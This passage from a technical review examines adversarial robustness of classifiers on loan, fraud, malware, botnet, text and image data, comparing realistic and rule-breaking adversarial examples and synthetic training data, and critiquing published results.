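| STG | Ordinary | 95.3 / 95.3 | 66.4 / 53.6 | 93.3 / 58.0 | 77.7 / 63.8 |
| STG | Adversarial | 95.1 / 95.1 | 15.6 / 12.1 | 94.3 / 90.0 | 62.6 / 45.2 |
| TabNet | Ordinary | 96.0 / 0.0 | 67.4 / 0.4 | 93.4 / 11.0 | 79.8 / 5.3 |
| TabNet | Adversarial | 0.2 / 0.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 99.5 / 91.8 | 98.4 / 58.4 |

The 63.8 for STG on the intensive-care data comes from the appendix. The paper's main table gives 50.3, which is probably a copying error because it is VIME's figure. All five malware models kept at least 93% accuracy under attack even after ordinary training, so the study of synthetic data leaves malware out.

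On credit scoring, adversarial training raised TabTransformer's accuracy under attack from 7.9% to 70.3% and RLN's from 0.0% to 63.0%. This accuracy is measured only on the class an attacker wants to escape, such as unpaid loans or phishing addresses, so it does not count false alarms.

The appendix reports accuracy over all records. TabTransformer's gain on credit holds up, since its accuracy over all loans fell only from 63.3% to 59.0%. TabNet's jump on phishing, from 11.0% to 91.8%, holds up less well, because after adversarial training it called so many addresses phishing that its overall accuracy fell from 94.6% to 70.0%. On the intensive-care data, TabNet reached 98.4% clean accuracy by predicting death for nearly everyone, and it was right about only 10.4% of all patients.

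TabNet failed in the opposite way on botnet traffic and credit. It almost stopped predicting the positive class, and its accuracy on that class fell to 0.2% and 0.0%, respectively.

### TabularBench: what the synthetic data added

Simonetto and colleagues compared the six sources of synthetic data, all with adversarial training, in 20 settings (four datasets and five networks). Cutmix, the simplest, gave the best accuracy under attack in 7 settings, and training without synthetic data was best in 4. If all seven options were equally good, each would come first in about 3 settings by chance, so some augmentation would still win most of the time. The augmentations' combined wins are therefore weak evidence for synthetic data in general, though Cutmix's 7 wins are better evidence.

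The gain was large in some settings. On the credit dataset, each of the six methods raised VIME's accuracy under attack from 10.4% to more than 50%. TVAE raised it to 66.1%, while VIME's accuracy over all loans fell only from 65.1% to 62.8%. But the same generator can help one network and harm another. GOGGLE raised VIME's accuracy under attack to 53.2% and cut RLN's from 63.0% to 32.0%.

Cutmix's win is surprising because its records often break rules that link features. Each value comes from a real record of the same class, so every feature stays within that class's range. But the loan formula links four features, and when a mixed record takes half of its 28 features from each of two parents, all four come from the same parent only about 10% of the time, or 22% if the parents have the same term. Without a repair step, most mixed loans would therefore have an instalment that doesn't match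 the rest of the record.

TabularBench does not report how many synthetic records broke the rules for any of the six methods. Its public collection includes synthetic data made with and without the rules enforced, but the paper does not compare models trained on the two versions. The benchmark therefore can't show whether valid synthetic records train better models than invalid ones.

Seventeen of the models trained with synthetic data reached 100% accuracy under attack. All of them had overall accuracy of 20.1% or less, because they assigned nearly every record to the same class. An attack can't change the output of a classifier that always predicts the same class. The main figures leave out such collapsed models, which would rank first if the results were sorted by robust accuracy alone.

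Simonetto and colleagues looked for the cause of the collapse by comparing WGAN's synthetic loans, which had led to it, with those from TableGAN and CTGAN, which they considered healthy. Statistical tests on single columns showed no pattern unique to WGAN, and a classifier could not tell WGAN's loans from TableGAN's. The researchers concluded that no obvious property of the data caused the collapse.

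The collapse on credit probably has a simpler explanation than a bad generator. In the paper's own tables, the predictions of TabNet, the network that collapsed, also had almost no correlation with the true labels when the "healthy" generators were used (0.015 with TableGAN and 0.031 with CTGAN). TabNet also collapsed after adversarial training with no synthetic data.

The tests showed one clear difference, in the label, where the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic reached 0.289. For a yes-or-no column, this statistic is the gap between two shares, so the share of unpaid loans differed by up to 29 percentage points between generators. Networks trained with CTGAN's data flagged more loans as bad, which would raise their accuracy on attacked bad loans even if they had not become harder to fool.

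### Why ignoring the rules overstates robustness

TabularBench also ran each attack without the rules. On the phishing data, the ordinary TabTransformer kept 82.5% accuracy against the attack without the rules and 8.9% against CAA. On the credit data, it kept 69.5% against the attack without the rules, the same as its clean accuracy, and 7.9% against CAA. The attack without the rules did less damage, even though it had more options, because it produced mostly impossible records, which the benchmark counted as failed attacks.

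Zeng and colleagues measured the same effect step by step on fraud and credit data. They attacked a small neural network with CAPGD, which could change each standardised feature by at most 0.1, and handled the rules in four ways. The table gives the average number of altered records that were valid and changed the network's prediction.

| How the rules enter | Lending Club loans | IEEE-CIS online payments | Sparkov simulated card payments |
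|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 3.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Discard invalid records afterwards | 3.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Repair after every step | 2,071.0 | 93.7 | 17.0 |
| Repair, and change only what a fraudster controls | 2,832.3 | 4.3 | 13.0 |

On roughly 26,800 test loans, the attack succeeded 3.7 times when validity was checked at the end and 2,071 times when examples were repaired during the attack. Grini and colleagues used the same kind of final check on network traffic and found that removing invalid flows eliminated most of the damage. The loan results show that such a drop can come from a weak attack rather than a safe model.

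Limiting the attacker had opposite effects on the two largest counts. On loans, the number of changed predictions stayed at about 2,830, but all of them were now valid, probably because the attack no longer changed records such as the number of credit accounts. On online payments, the network relied mostly on features a fraudster can't change, so almost no attacks succeeded. The loan counts may be slightly too high because the published procedure overwrites the instalment after enforcing the budget, so the new instalment can be further from the original than the budget allows.

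Zeng and colleagues then compared defences against the attack in the last row, using the area under the precision–recall curve. This area is 1 when every risky record ranks above every safe one. For a random ranking, it is about equal to the share of risky records, which is 0.20 for the loans.

| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping extreme values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 |
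| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 |

Clipping is a defence that limits the range of each feature. Before a record reaches the network, clipping moves any value more than three standard deviations from its feature's mean back to that limit. It did not improve the loan result and made the other two results worse. An attack that moves each value by a tenth of a standard deviation rarely pushes one past the limit, so most of the values that clipping changes are genuine extremes. In fraud data, those may be the values that reveal the fraud.

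## Malware, botnets and text: does training on impossible inputs help?

On the loan data, an attack that ignored the rules made the classifier look safe because nearly all the records it altered were impossible. Such records are a bad test of a model, but they could still be useful for training. Vitorino and colleagues held that unrealistic examples only harm training. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested this by hardening models on quickly generated examples that ignored the rules, then attacking the models with slower methods that produce only inputs a real attacker could use.

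### Why impossible inputs could help

Let $S$ be the set of changes within the perturbation budget and $\Omega$ the application's rules. For any model,

$$\max_{\delta \in S,\ x+\delta \models \Omega} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\ \le\ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

The left side is the most damage an attacker can do while obeying the input constraints, and the right side is the most damage possible with the same budget when the constraints are ignored. A model that withstands every change in $S$ therefore withstands every realistic change in $S$, and the constraints don't have to be written down.

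This works only if the realistic attack stays inside $S$ and training finds changes close to the worst ones. In *Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification*, Drichel, Meyer and Meyer (2024) point out that an attacker who can choose any internal vector is stronger than one who needs a valid domain name, but that training against the stronger attacker may waste model capacity on inputs nobody can send.

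Impossible inputs are attractive for training because they are much faster to generate. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured 0.002 seconds per malware example for projected gradient descent (PGD) and 45.3 seconds for the realistic attack. At those rates, generating 1,500 examples takes 3 seconds with PGD and about 19 hours with the realistic attack.

### Botnets: full protection from examples that broke the rules

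A botnet is a group of infected computers under one operator's control, and the classifier's task is to recognise its traffic. The realistic attack was FENCE, which Chernikova and Oprea (2019), in *FENCE*, designed for data with linked features. In outline, it repeats four steps:

1. Find the feature whose change would most reduce the classifier's suspicion.
2. Find its family, meaning the features that the rules tie to it.
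3. Change one representative feature, then recalculate the rest of the family so that the rules still hold.
4. If the record is now too far from the original, halve the change until it fits.

Suppose a record has 10 connections of 200 bytes each, for a total of 2,000 bytes. If FENCE raises the number of connections to 12 and keeps their size the same, it also updates the total to 2,400. These updates keep every intermediate record possible, but someone has to write the update procedure for each family of dependent features in each new application.

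Dyrmishi and colleagues trained a neural network on traffic from each of three botnets. They ran adversarial training for 10 epochs with either PGD or FENCE, using the same budget. All the FENCE examples obeyed a written list of rules, and none of the PGD examples did. The table gives, in percent, the area under the ROC curve (AUC) on unaltered traffic and the accuracy on botnet records attacked with FENCE. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random botnet record above a random normal one.

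| Botnet | Training | AUC, unaltered | Accuracy under FENCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | Ordinary | 97.54 | 0.00 |
| Neris | PGD | 97.30 | 100 |
| Neris | FENCE | 96.61 | 100 |
| Rbot | Ordinary | 63.52 | 84.85 |
| Rbot | PGD | 63.52 | 100 |
| Rbot | FENCE | 59.64 | 100 |
| Virut | Ordinary | 79.96 | 70.84 |
| Virut | PGD | 78.75 | 100 |
| Virut | FENCE | 71.91 | 100 |

The impossible examples protected the model as well as the realistic ones and did less harm to its ordinary performance. On Virut, FENCE training cost 8 points of AUC and PGD training cost about 1. (The paper's prose gives gains of 96% for PGD and 95.3% for FENCE, which don't match its own table, but either way the two methods are nearly level.)

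The perfect scores still call for some caution. Accuracy under attack, unlike AUC, depends on the threshold at which the model raises an alarm. A model could therefore reach 100% by flagging all traffic, much as the collapsed TabularBench models did, with no change in its AUC. The paper reports no false alarm rates for these models, and fewer than 1% of the training records were botnet traffic. On Rbot, even the ordinary model ranked traffic only somewhat better than chance.

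### Malware: no protection, even from examples that obeyed the rules

The malware dataset, which TabularBench also uses, contained equal numbers of malicious and harmless Windows programs, with features such as imported functions and byte frequencies. The classifier was a random forest. The realistic attack, AIMED, alters the program file itself and runs each version in an isolated environment to check that it still works.

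Dyrmishi and colleagues compared AIMED with PGD and with MoEvA2, a genetic search they ran with and without written rules on the features. Each method supplied 1,500 altered programs or feature records, and the team retrained the forest once on the enlarged data.

| Examples added | Obeyed the written rules | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy under AIMED |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.60 | 76.25 |
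| PGD | 0% | 90.60 | 76.83 |
| MoEvA2 without rules | 2% | 90.71 | 75.35 |
| MoEvA2 with rules | 100% | 90.60 | 75.75 |
| AIMED | 100% | 91.20 | 95.24 |

The attack started from about 1,069 malicious programs that the forest had detected, so PGD's gain is about six programs and AIMED's is about 200.

The fourth row matters most for anyone who checks synthetic data against a list of rules. Its examples passed every check but were useless, whereas the botnet examples worked despite failing the checks. A record can satisfy every rule without corresponding to any program that runs. *Phantomware* (2026), a paper on generating training data for new malware, adds that even a valid change to a program may be irrelevant to the detector.

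The methods also differed in ways other than realism. A random forest has no gradients, so the team computed the PGD examples on a separate neural network and then trained the forest on them. As with A2PM, the same attack generated both the training and test examples, which inflates the 95.24%. The forest was also trained on one fixed batch of attacks, whereas the botnet models were trained on new ones throughout.

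### Text: part of the gain

For text, the unrealistic attack was DeepWordBug, which misspells influential words. The realistic attacks, TextFooler and PWWS, replace words with synonyms. A spelling and grammar checker flagged 87.4% of the successful DeepWordBug sentences and 7.31% of the successful TextFooler sentences.

Dyrmishi and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on film reviews, offensive tweets and news. They trained each hardened model for one epoch in the ordinary way and four on altered sentences. Each cell below gives accuracy under two attacks, TextFooler first and then PWWS.

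| Data | Ordinary training | Trained on misspellings | Trained on TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.49 / 12.22 | 9.34 / 19.57 | 17.72 / 27.51 |
| Offensive tweets | 11.56 / 18.45 | 19.20 / 28.01 | 43.21 / 44.95 |
| News | 16.07 / 32.37 | 17.29 / 39.87 | 26.14 / 45.72 |

PWWS gives the fairer comparison because no model was trained on it. Against PWWS, training on misspellings gave 36% to 56% of the improvement that training on synonyms gave. Against TextFooler, it gave only 12% to 31%. Neither kind of training made the models safe, since accuracy under attack stayed below 50% in every case.

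Adversarial training did not lower the news models' accuracy on unaltered text. Accuracy on tweets fell from 81.04% to 77.11% after training on misspellings and to 78.47% after training on TextFooler examples. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 83.68% to 80.49% with TextFooler but barely fell with misspellings.

### Four times as many examples

Impossible examples take little compute to generate, so a defender could make more of them. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested this by extending the training on misspellings from 5 epochs to 20 and raising the number of added malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000. Accuracy on text fluctuated but never matched the level reached with five epochs of TextFooler, and accuracy on malware stayed flat. They did not try this on botnets, where PGD had already reached 100%.

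They conclude that if unrealistic examples bring no improvement on a small scale, they never will, however much computing is used. A fourfold increase in the number of examples is too small to support that claim. In the time AIMED took to make 1,500 examples, PGD could have made about 34 million. More importantly, the test kept the size of the changes the same. If realistic changes are far larger, adding more examples with small changes can't cover them, but allowing larger changes might.

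### Direction, distance and features

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the different outcomes by how closely the impossible examples resemble the realistic ones. They argue that impossible examples help if they change the same features of a record as the real attack, in the same direction and by about the same amount.

They measure direction by cosine similarity. If one attack changes a record by the vector $a$ and another changes it by $b$, then

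$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The result is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions, and the size of the changes has no effect on it. To measure distance, they define aggressiveness as

$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{D(x, \hat{x})}{D(x, x^{nn})}$$

Here $D$ is the Euclidean distance, $\hat{x}$ is the altered record, and $x^{nn}$ is the nearest real record that the model correctly classifies as the attacker's target class.

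In the exam example, Cho's record is (14, 11), and the nearest correctly classified fail is Ben's, (18, 8), which is 5 away. Moving Cho to (13, 10) is a change of 1.41, so its aggressiveness is 0.28. Moving Cho to (14, 10) also produces a wrong "fail", with an aggressiveness of 0.2. The cosine between the two changes is 0.71.

The table lists the measures alongside the results. The last column shows the improvement from unrealistic examples as a share of the improvement from realistic ones, using TextFooler for text and PGD for malware.

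| Data | Cosine | Aggressiveness, cheap | Aggressiveness, realistic | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 31% |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 24% |
| Neris | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 100% |
| Rbot | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 100% |
| Virut | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 100% |
| Malware | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | 3% |

The direction of the perturbations distinguishes malware from the botnet and text tasks, but distance does not explain the results. On Neris and Virut, the PGD examples moved only about a quarter as far as the FENCE examples, yet training on them gave complete protection. Dyrmishi and colleagues call these gaps in distance low because they subtract the scores (0.37 and 0.41) instead of dividing them. On text, the unrealistic and realistic examples matched almost perfectly in distance and closely in direction, but the unrealistic ones gave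 less than a third of the gain that the realistic ones did.

Some of the measurements are also weaker than they look. For text, the team measured the direction in which attacks move examples in the model's last hidden layer. A two-class model separates its classes largely along one line in that layer, so any successful attack is likely to move examples in the same direction. For malware, the published standard deviation of aggressiveness is 0 for AIMED and 629.34 for MoEvA2, whose mean is 0.02. Scores that are never negative can't have that mean and that standard deviation across 1,500 examples, so the two entries are probably swapped. If so, a few extreme programs produce most of AIMED's average of 42.26, and a typical AIMED example is much less aggressive.

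The features that the attacks changed fit the explanation better. On Neris, PGD and FENCE both changed the same feature most, the total bytes sent over one port. On malware, AIMED changed many features that describe imported functions, whereas MoEvA2 changed only byte frequencies. For text, the explanation depends on how spread out the adversarial examples are. TextFooler sentences scored up to twice as high as misspelled ones on a dispersion measure, but the measure adds up distances instead of averaging them, so an attack with more successes scores higher even if its examples are no more spread out.

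The inequality at the start of this section offers a simpler explanation for the botnet results. FENCE and PGD had the same budget of 12, so every FENCE example lay inside the region PGD searched. PGD's distances were short because it stopped as soon as it fooled the model. But the model changed after each batch, so PGD had to find new ways to fool it, and short steps could gradually push the decision boundary outward. For malware, AIMED's largest changes went well beyond PGD's, and the single batch of examples could not adapt to the retrained forest.

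### The case for realistic examples only

In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) argue that a malware detector should train on all the changes an attacker can make and on no others, because adversarial training biases a model towards resisting particular changes and can weaken it against others. They cite Dyrmishi and colleagues in support, but the botnet result contradicts their advice to leave out changes an attacker can't make.

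The detector reads reports of what a program does when it runs, such as which files it opens. An automated attacker learns to add or replace entries in ways that a working program could reproduce. At first the attacker evaded the detector almost every time, but after several rounds of retraining it never did. That result applies only to these kinds of change, and the malicious programs came from just three families.

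Even in this strict approach, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues edited the reports directly, because building and running a real program for each change would have taken about seven years. The editing took 45 hours, and they checked by hand that the edits were consistent with working programs. They note that defenders need only feature values that a real attack could produce, not the attack itself.

Galovic, Bosansky and Lisy (2021) made a more direct comparison in *Improving Robustness of Malware Classifiers using Adversarial Strings*. Their classifier judges a program by the names of the files it uses, which a network first turns into vectors. They trained one version on altered vectors and another on altered vectors decoded into actual names. Under attacks that targeted each classifier, the version trained on names had an accuracy of 85.05% and the version trained on vectors 65.43%. Their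 accuracy on unaltered data was similar, at 91.18% and 91.84% respectively.

### What newer experiments found

Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, give the strongest evidence against training on impossible examples. Their detector converts a Windows program into an image and updates itself every month. They hardened it with small changes to every pixel, whether or not a working program could produce the resulting image. They also hardened it with malicious programs altered so that they still run. Then they attacked it with altered programs.

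| Training | Realistic attacks that succeeded | Unaltered malware detected | Hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| Pixel changes, small budget | 11.6% to 15.0% | 66.6% to 69.0% | 0.71 to 1.08 |
| Pixel changes, large budget | 10.2% to 14.8% | 57.5% to 60.1% | 0.71 to 1.08 |
| Altered programs, recent malware only | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| Altered programs, old and recent malware | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

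Pixel training gave no reliable protection, and the larger budget lowered detection by 10 to 13 points. Here, training on impossible examples only degraded the model. It also saved little time, since altering only the recent programs took about as long as the pixel methods. The monthly results vary widely, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points for the unhardened detector, so small differences in the second column mean little.

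This fits the inequality, because the realistic attack makes large changes in a few places and so falls outside the pixel budget, which allows small changes everywhere. The last row also shows that training on realistic examples can badly weaken a detector. When Li and colleagues replaced the older malware in the training data with altered versions, the detector missed more than two-thirds of unaltered malware.

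Drichel and colleagues found a case where impossible examples help. Some botnets generate thousands of domain names to stay in contact with their operator, and classifiers are trained to recognise these names. Ordinary gradient attacks change the vectors that represent the characters, and the results almost never correspond to a real name. The team trained classifiers on these altered vectors, on valid names derived from them, and on both.

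Training on impossible vectors often protected the classifier against valid names better than training on valid names did. Under one attack, the share of malicious names that the classifier missed fell from 80% to 61% after training on valid names and to 31% after training on impossible vectors. Under another, it fell from 98% to 25% after training on valid names but only to 96% after training on impossible vectors. Training on both worked best on average, beating impossible vectors alone by 10.15% and valid names alone by 3.6%, so valid names were the better choice of the two.

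One attack still got 96% of its names past the classifier trained on both. But the hardened classifiers did better on average than the unhardened ones in an ordinary test, which mixed malicious names with 373 million harmless ones from a company's network.

The variety of the training attacks may matter as much as their validity. *REPLICANT* (2026), a study of Android malware, compared training on attacks optimised for one program at a time with training on the more varied attacks tried by a learned strategy. The varied attacks gave better protection against an attacker the detector had not seen in training. Both kinds of training lowered the detector's initial F1 score, one by an average of 5.6 points and the other by 3.1.

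## Images: a known pixel range and generated training data

For images, the feature range is known in advance, so the range rule only requires clipping pixel values to their limits, which are usually rescaled to 0 and 1. Correct clipping makes attacks stronger and guarantees tighter, but it does almost nothing to separate photographs from random noise. Useful synthetic images come from generative models.

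### Clipping after every step

After each step, projected gradient descent moves every pixel back inside its allowed interval. For a pixel that started at $x$, the perturbation budget and the pixel range together set that interval to

$$[\,\max(0,\ x-\varepsilon),\ \min(1,\ x+\varepsilon)\,]$$

Most experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The usual budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. For a pixel at 0.98, the budget alone would allow values from 0.949 to 1.011. Pixel values cannot exceed 1, so the pixel can get darker by 0.031 but brighter by only 0.02. If the attack keeps brightening the pixel in steps of 2/255, its value goes to 0.988, then 0.996, then 1, and stays there.

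Clipping once at the end also produces a valid image, but the attack then follows gradients computed on images with pixels brighter than white. Any weakness it finds there may disappear after clipping. Without clipping, the attack can succeed with impossible images, which makes the classifier look weaker than it is.

How often the pixel range limit matters depends on the images. If pixel values were evenly spread, about 6% of them would lie within 8/255 of 0 or 1. In MNIST digits, most pixels are pure black, so the limit halves the allowed interval for most of the image.

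A common mistake is to clip in the wrong units. Many programs normalise pixels before passing them to the network, by subtracting the average pixel value and dividing by the standard deviation. If these are 0.5 and 0.25, the limits of 0 and 1 become −2 and 2, and a pixel at 0.98 becomes 1.92. Clipping normalised values to between 0 and 1 lowers this pixel to 1, which is 0.75 in ordinary units, a change more than seven times the budget of 8/255. It also raises every pixel darker than 0.5 to 0.5. The budget needs converting too, because 8/255 in normalised units is only 2/255 in ordinary units. The simplest remedy is to make normalisation the network's first layer, so that the attack works on ordinary pixel values.

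### When the pixel range changes the best attack

Clipping to the valid pixel range matters far more under an L1 budget, which caps the sum of the absolute changes, than under a budget that caps the change to each pixel. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) used an L1 budget of 12 on CIFAR-10, where an image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). If pixels had no limits, the best step would put the whole change of 12 on the one value with the largest gradient, but pixel values run from 0 to 1, so none can change by more than 1.

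Take an image with only three values, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5, whose loss has gradients of 3, 2 and −1. With an L1 budget of 1, an attack could take these steps:

| Step | New values | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the pixel range | 1.9, 0.2, 0.5 | 3.0, but the image is impossible |
| Ignore the range, then clip | 1.0, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Push each value to its limit, largest gradient first, until the budget runs out | 1.0, 1.0, 0.4 | 2.0 |

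Croce and Hein proved that the last method gives the best possible step when the loss is linear. On an image with random pixel values, it changes more than $2\varepsilon$ values on average, because a pixel can move by only about half the range. A budget of 12 therefore spreads over more than 24 values.

Earlier attacks also left part of their L1 budget unused because they projected an image onto the budget as if pixels had no limits, then clipped it to the valid range. Suppose two pixel values of 0.9 and 0.2 have moved to 1.9 and 0.6, and the budget is 0.6. The projection shrinks both changes by 0.4, leaving changes of 0.6 and 0, and clipping then cuts the first to 0.1, a sixth of the budget. The nearest point that respects both limits is (1.0, 0.6), which uses 0.5. Croce and Hein showed that finding this point takes about as long as projecting onto the L1 budget alone.

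The full attack, L1-APGD, starts by changing a fifth of all the values and gradually concentrates on fewer. For the first 60% of its steps, it searches within budgets three times and then twice as large as the real one, always staying within the pixel range. Compared with seven other attacks on 12 CIFAR-10 models, using 1,000 test images, it lowered accuracy the most on 11. The exception was a model with masked gradients, whose accuracy fell to 20.2% under an attack that only queries the model's outputs.

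Croce and Hein then combined L1-APGD with two other attacks. Against this combination, two defences with published robust accuracies of 81.18% and 59.63% scored 15.1% and 7.6%, though they had to retrain the first model from its authors' code. Three other models with published accuracies of 53% to 55% fell to between 46.5% and 51.9%. The exact projection strengthened older L1 attacks only slightly, so most of the drop comes from the attack's overall design.

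The stronger attack also produced a better defence. Earlier adversarial training with an ordinary L1 attack had given less than 8% robust accuracy. Croce and Hein trained a small network with ten steps of L1-APGD and reached 60.3%, compared with 51.9% for the next best model. The comparison favours their network because it was trained only for this budget, while the closest competing models were trained for three kinds of budget at once. They are not sure why the earlier training failed, but suspect that the ordinary attack always changes about the same number of values, so training never covers the rest of the allowed set.

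### Guarantees within the pixel range

Adversarial training protects against attacks that a search can find, whereas certified training calculates an upper bound on the loss over every allowed change to the input and trains the network to reduce that bound. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) replaces each pixel with an interval and passes the intervals through the network layer by layer. A layer with weights $W$ and offsets $b$ turns intervals with centres $\mu$ and half-widths $r$ into intervals with centres $W\mu + b$ and half-widths $|W|\,r$.

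In the paper's formula, the first intervals run from $x-\varepsilon$ to $x+\varepsilon$, without clipping to $[0, 1]$. A guarantee over these intervals holds for every valid image within them, but it also covers invalid images, which makes it harder to obtain. Suppose a network takes a black pixel $a = 0$ and a white pixel $c = 1$, its score is $2a + c - 0.5$, and a positive score is correct. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the unclipped intervals give scores from −0.4 to 1.4, so the correct label is not guaranteed. With clipping, $a$ runs from 0 to 0.3 and $c$ from 0.7 to 1, so the lowest score is 0.2 and the correct label is guaranteed.

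On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, the 2018 method reduced the share of images without a guarantee from 19.32% to 8.05%. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, that share was still 67.96%.

Liu, Salzmann and Süsstrunk (2019), in *Training Provably Robust Models by Polyhedral Envelope Regularization*, build the limits directly into the calculation. Their method draws flat boundaries around an image, inside which the label provably cannot change, and measures the distance to the nearest boundary. With limits on the pixels, it works in rounds:

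1. Find the smallest change that reaches the boundary, ignoring the limits.
2. Move any pixel that has left the range back to its limit and fix it there.
3. Recalculate the other pixels, and repeat until all are within the range.

Suppose the boundary lies where $3\Delta_1 + 4\Delta_2 = 1$ for changes $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ to pixels at 0.98 and 0.5. The shortest change that reaches it is (0.12, 0.16), with a length of 0.2, but this takes the first pixel to 1.10, above the maximum of 1. If the first pixel's change is fixed at 0.02, the second pixel must change by 0.235, and the length becomes 0.236. The pixel range therefore increases the distance to the boundary by 18% without any change to the network. Liu and colleagues usually needed no more than five rounds of fixing pixels in this way.

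### Almost everything in the pixel box is static

Each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has 256 possible levels, so the valid pixel range allows about $10^{7398}$ images, nearly all of which look like static. Restricting each class to its own observed pixel ranges hardly helps, as UnbiasedNets found on MNIST. Static is useful when the training target is "no class", but worthless as an example of a cat or a ship.

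A box doesn't capture how pixels vary together. In their 2021 work on generated images, Gowal and colleagues first tried a very simple model that does. For each CIFAR-10 class, they fitted a multivariate Gaussian to the 5,000 training images, with an average for each pixel and a covariance for each pair. They drew 100,000 images per class, one million in all, and kept every one. The images are extremely blurry.

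They then trained a WideResNet, a standard type of image classifier, and varied the share of real images in each training batch. Every share between 50% and 90% improved robust accuracy. The best share, 80%, raised it by 0.93 points, from 54.44% to 55.37%. Accuracy fell when less than half the images were real. Ten networks trained without generated images had a standard deviation of 0.39 points, so the gain is a little over two standard deviations. Choosing the best of several shares slightly inflates the gain, but it is still about as large as the gain from established improvements to adversarial training.

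### Conditions under which generated data help

Gowal and colleagues gave a set of sufficient conditions for generated images to work as well as unlimited real ones. For a network of limited size there are two:

1. The ordinary classifier that labels the generated images is right on every realistic image.
2. The generator produces images with the same distribution as the real ones.

The blurry Gaussian images are nowhere near the second condition. For a network of unlimited size, two weaker conditions can replace it:

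- The generator never produces an unrealistic image that is within the budget of a realistic one but gets a different label.
- The generator has some chance of producing images in every region of realistic images.

The first of these weaker conditions prevents contradictory labels, and the second ensures that training includes realistic images. Unrealistic images do no harm if the network is large enough to fit them too. A smaller network has to use some of its capacity on them, which would explain why too many Gaussian images lowered accuracy.

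Uniform static also technically has some chance of landing in every realistic region, but that chance is so small that no training set would contain a recognisable photograph. The conditions therefore don't show how much data training needs. Strictly speaking, static and Gaussian draws also break the rule against contradictory labels, since they can produce any image. Gowal and colleagues rely on random draws being very unlikely to hit an adversarial example.

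They also tested how accurate the labels have to be. Their main labelling classifier was right on 95.68% of CIFAR-10 test images. With labels from a classifier that was right on only 74.47%, a WideResNet trained on one million images from a diffusion model reached 58.15% robust accuracy, compared with 60.73% using the better labels. Both figures beat 57.14%, which was then the record for training without extra real photographs.

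### From blurry images to diffusion models

Repeating the experiment with five generators shows how much the images matter. Each generator supplied one million images to train the same type of network. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares statistics of a recognition network's activations on generated and real images, and lower is better. For the third column, Gowal and colleagues found each generated image's nearest neighbour among training images, test images and other generated images. With a perfect generator, each group would supply a third of the nearest neighbours.

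| Generator | FID | Nearest neighbour is a test image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian per class | 117.62 | 0.2% | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 12.1% | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 14.8% | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 27.2% | 58.17% |
| DDPM (diffusion) | 3.15 | 29.2% | 60.73% |

StyleGAN2 had a better FID than the diffusion model but trained a less robust classifier. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to its samples covering the real distribution slightly less well, with signs that it had memorised some training images. With 100 million diffusion images and a larger network, they reached 66.10% robust accuracy, slightly above the 65.87% of the best earlier model trained with extra real photographs. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process* (Ouyang, Xie and Cheng, 2023) reports that generating those images took more than 99 days of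 GPU time.

Later work used better diffusion models and more images. The table gives CIFAR-10 results at the 8/255 budget under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that has become the standard test. Most rows come from Huang and colleagues. The 300-million row comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), and the last row comes from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues).

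| Synthetic images | Network | Unaltered accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.62% | 55.27% |
| 1 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| 20 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| 50 million | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 300 million | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 50 million | Vision transformer, large | 95.76% | 74.97% |

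The number of images changes between rows, but the networks also get bigger and train for longer. When Wu and colleagues trained the large transformer on the same 50 million images, it reached 72.17% after 2,000 passes and 74.97% after 10,000, so longer training alone added 2.8 points.

The highest robust accuracy on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for such models, is 75.28%, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). The model that reached it, a WideResNet-94-16 with a modification called MeanSparse, classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. On unaltered images, the 98 CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard for this budget are on average 12 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier, and 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

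Generated images also improve robust accuracy on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. Huang and colleagues raised one network's robust accuracy from 49.40% to 54.34% at a perturbation budget of 4/255 by adding four million generated images. Gowal and colleagues had gained less than one percentage point on ImageNet in 2021.

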